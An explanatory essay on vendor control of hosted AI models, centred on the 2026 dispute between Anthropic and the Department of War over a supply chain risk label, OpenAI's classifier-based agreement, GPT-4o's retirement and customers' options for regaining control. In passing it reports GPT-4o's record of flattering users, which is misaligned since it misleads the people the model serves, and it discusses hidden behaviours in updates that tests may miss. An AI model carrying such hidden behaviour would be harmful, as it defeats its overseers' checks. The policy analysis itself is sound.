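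US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks a target without a human decision.

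In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that his department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop those as well, and it refused on 26 February. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a *supply chain risk*, which lets the department exclude a supplier, including as a subcontractor, on national security grounds. He made the formal decision on 3 March.

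The justification came in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reports that government lawyers repeated the warning in a March court filing and added that Anthropic might do so if it felt somebody was crossing its "red lines".

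Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

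### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered that its role ended once it supplied the model to the Department or a contractor, and that it had no way to interfere after that. Once Claude was running in the Department's systems, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or read what people typed into it. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

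Anthropic also could not send a small update to the running model. It had to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Department and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. The Department could therefore already refuse an update, which most customers of hosted models cannot do.

The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and its argument changed. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, and its lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

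### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech, and had not given it a proper chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had misused the law behind the label, which covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. In her view, the law was aimed at covert acts and did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on its contract terms.

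Lin wrote that many software suppliers could hide an unwanted function in an update. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. A few days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to force Anthropic to supply Claude. The day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

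The Department had imposed a second ban under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that could review this ban, upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The 2018 law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade association, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. On that reading, neither word requires bad intent, and the court wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

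### How much depended on remote control

Before the hearing, the appeals court asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic's actions before delivery turned out to matter much more than its actions afterward.

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied mainly on three facts: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over a foreign operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. None of these facts depends on a live connection to the model. One known set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly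 to resolve those refusals, and saw no sign that the agency suspected malice.

Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied briefly that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had made the same argument at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* quotes him as saying that it hardly mattered whether one looked at the current model or the one everyone knew the Department would need three months later.

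So the decision barely rested on the vendor's power to alter a running model, and the ban would probably have survived without that power. The decision did rest on the vendor's power to decide what the next version will do. This is a realistic view of the customer's dependence, because even a customer that can refuse every update will eventually need better models, and only the vendor can make the next Claude.

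This is a weaker reason for singling out Anthropic, because every AI vendor trains restrictions into its models. The Department's tests of each new version would also have caught many unwelcome changes, though not all. Tests of any vendor's model often miss rare behaviours, and one that somebody had deliberately hidden would be even harder to find.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deceptive, intentionally subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

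The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But they also disagreed about motive, which the wording doesn't explain. Lin found retaliation for speech, whereas the appeals court's majority wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual", as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The majority pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Department kept giving it work, including a contract worth up to $200 million.

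On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The ban under the 2018 law remains in force.

### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the label, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents the company's continuing control as a safeguard. The Department uses the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the safety systems around them. OpenAI says this lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines, "including running and updating classifiers". It also keeps security-cleared staff involved and can end the contract if the government breaches it.

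OpenAI therefore has a kind of control that Anthropic says it never had over Claude Gov. OpenAI could tighten a classifier overnight and block a Department request that had worked the day before. The Department accepted this control while alleging that Anthropic could interfere with operations.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic did not. This fits the majority's view that the dispute was about a contract term, but it fits Michael's memo much less well. If a vendor's ability to alter a model during operations were an unacceptable risk in itself, the OpenAI agreement would carry that risk too.

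It is harder to judge how well the arrangement protects OpenAI's red lines. A classifier can recognise a request to design a weapon, but a request to match names against phone records looks the same whether or not a court has authorised the search. The published clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI adds that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which the agreement doesn't allow. This argument is reasonable for a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its signals, but less so for a system with a reliable connection.

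OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes to them would not loosen the limits. On 2 March, OpenAI added explicit wording against domestic surveillance, and the Department confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

### The case for and against vendor control

A vendor usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic based its limits on its understanding of "how these particular models behave", and that it did not think Claude could carry out autonomous warfare reliably. A vendor can also refuse uses that the law does not yet cover. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

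The main argument on the other side is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public. It also argued that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. The majority agreed that balancing such risks was a job for the President and the Secretary of War (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

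Delay could be a problem even if the vendor always granted exceptions. According to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack might not have time to call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

It matters a great deal whether a customer knows about a limit before signing. The Department could read Anthropic's two restrictions, object to them and buy from somebody else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move. A customer has no such choice about a restriction the vendor adds later. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, and any customer of a hosted model could reasonably have the same worry about its vendor.

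Customers also have to consider who can give the vendor orders. When the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, including customers not involved in the dispute. In the Pentagon case, the government used its power as a buyer. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If vendors give in to such demands, a government may have more say over the models other customers use than those customers do.

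### Losing a model in everyday use

Most people who depend on a hosted model don't negotiate a contract and have no testing team. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

In a 2026 study of the protest, which used the hashtag #Keep4o, Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts. Some people had built their work around the model, while others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai found that the loss of choice helped turn separate complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts show that some users did not see a model with better test scores as a substitute, but because they come from a campaign, they can't show how common such feelings were among all ChatGPT users.

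OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that could mean several hundred thousand people. Developers had much longer to switch, because OpenAI kept dated versions of GPT-4o available through its API.

There was also a good case for retiring GPT-4o, given its history of flattery and its weaker responses to people in distress. Some of the users most attached to it may have been among those it served worst. That is a stronger reason to steer vulnerable people away from the model than to remove it overnight from someone who used it to edit novels.

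A vendor can also cut off a whole product. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, an AI teddy bear that used GPT-4o, had told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual fetishes. OpenAI suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy, for breaking its policies. FoloToy withdrew its toys, reviewed them and resumed selling the bear within weeks.

Vendor control worked well here. OpenAI couldn't redesign the toy, but it could cut off the toy's conversation much faster than a regulator could have organised a recall. However, such a suspension applies to the developer's account, so it can also disable products that have caused no problems, and the families who own them have no say.

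The Moxie robot lost its servers because its maker, Embodied, ran out of money. Embodied sold Moxie for $799 as a companion for children, and the robot needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024, Embodied told parents that an investor had pulled out and that it would have to close, which would leave Moxie without its main functions. Some parents had to explain this to children who thought of the robot as a friend.

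Embodied then released OpenMoxie, free software that lets an owner run a replacement server at home. To use it, owners had to install a final update while the company's servers were still working. The replacement sends conversations to OpenAI's models through the owner's account, so the robot no longer depends on Embodied but still depends on a model vendor.

### Ways to regain control

Customers can take back some control, but nearly every way of doing so makes repairs slower or risks a weaker model.

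| Approach | What the customer gains | Effect on repairs | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a model with open weights | Decides when to change or retire it | Must find and install every fix itself | Often a weaker model to begin with |
| Approve each update | Can test a version and refuse it | Fixes wait for approval | Improvements arrive late |
| Isolated deployment | The vendor can't see, alter or switch off the running copy | The vendor can't see faults for itself | Still needs the vendor for the next version |
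| Contractual notice | Time to test, adapt or leave | None, if urgent repairs are exempt | None |
| A second supplier | Somewhere else to send requests | Can switch without waiting for a repair | The reserve model may do worse |

Open weights give users the most control, because nobody can recall them. A toy running such a model on a home server would have kept working after Embodied shut down. But its owner would have been responsible for noticing any dangerous advice it gave children, and nobody could have suspended it remotely.

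Approving each update is a compromise, and its value depends on how often updates help. Suppose Tillhelp takes 14 days to approve an update. If a typical repair would prevent 50 bad drafts a day, the delay results in 700 bad drafts. If a typical bad update would spoil 200 drafts a day for four days before the vendor rolled it back, refusing it prevents 800. With equal numbers of repairs and bad updates, Tillhelp ends up with slightly fewer bad drafts. With six repairs and three bad updates a year, the delays result in 4,200 bad drafts and the refusals prevent only 2,400, even if Tillhelp's tests catch every bad update.

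Tillhelp could do better by approving urgent repairs within a day and taking the full 14 days for everything else. But the vendor would have to keep old versions of its models and classifiers running for every customer that had not yet approved the new ones. Vendors will probably offer this only to customers who pay a lot for it.

Isolated deployment, the arrangement for Claude Gov, protects a customer from sudden changes and keeps the vendor from reading its data, but it also makes faults harder to repair. Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts, so it relied on the Department to report problems, and each replacement had to pass a new round of tests. An isolated customer also still needs the next version, as the appeals court's reasoning shows.

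A very large customer can try to buy the right to modify a model without the vendor. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon needs contractors to grant it the intellectual property rights to modify and upgrade military AI systems "with or without their participation". The Pentagon would also need the weights, skilled staff and a lot of computing power. Few vendors would agree to such terms with an ordinary customer.

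Contractual notice costs the customer the least, and for most product makers it is the most realistic thing to ask for. It gives them time but doesn't let them keep the model. It also fails in the most sudden cases. No notice clause would have kept Fable 5 running after the government's order, and a company that has run out of money probably couldn't honour a promise of notice. A buyer of something like Moxie would be better protected if the maker had to deposit its server software with a third party, which would release it if the company closed.

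A second supplier helps in those cases. Suppose Tillhelp's shops need 1,000 drafts a day, and its main model produces 960 good ones while its reserve model would produce 900. If the main model is unavailable for 19 days, as Fable 5 was, switching gives the shops 1,140 fewer good drafts than usual. Without a reserve, they would lose all 18,240. To be ready to switch, Tillhelp has to maintain prompts and tests for both models all year, and that work is wasted if the main model never goes down.

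Switching models takes time even when a customer already has a second supplier. The Department of War had agreements with both OpenAI and xAI when it banned Claude, which it had called a threat to national security. It still gave its offices up to 180 days to remove the model and required Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime.
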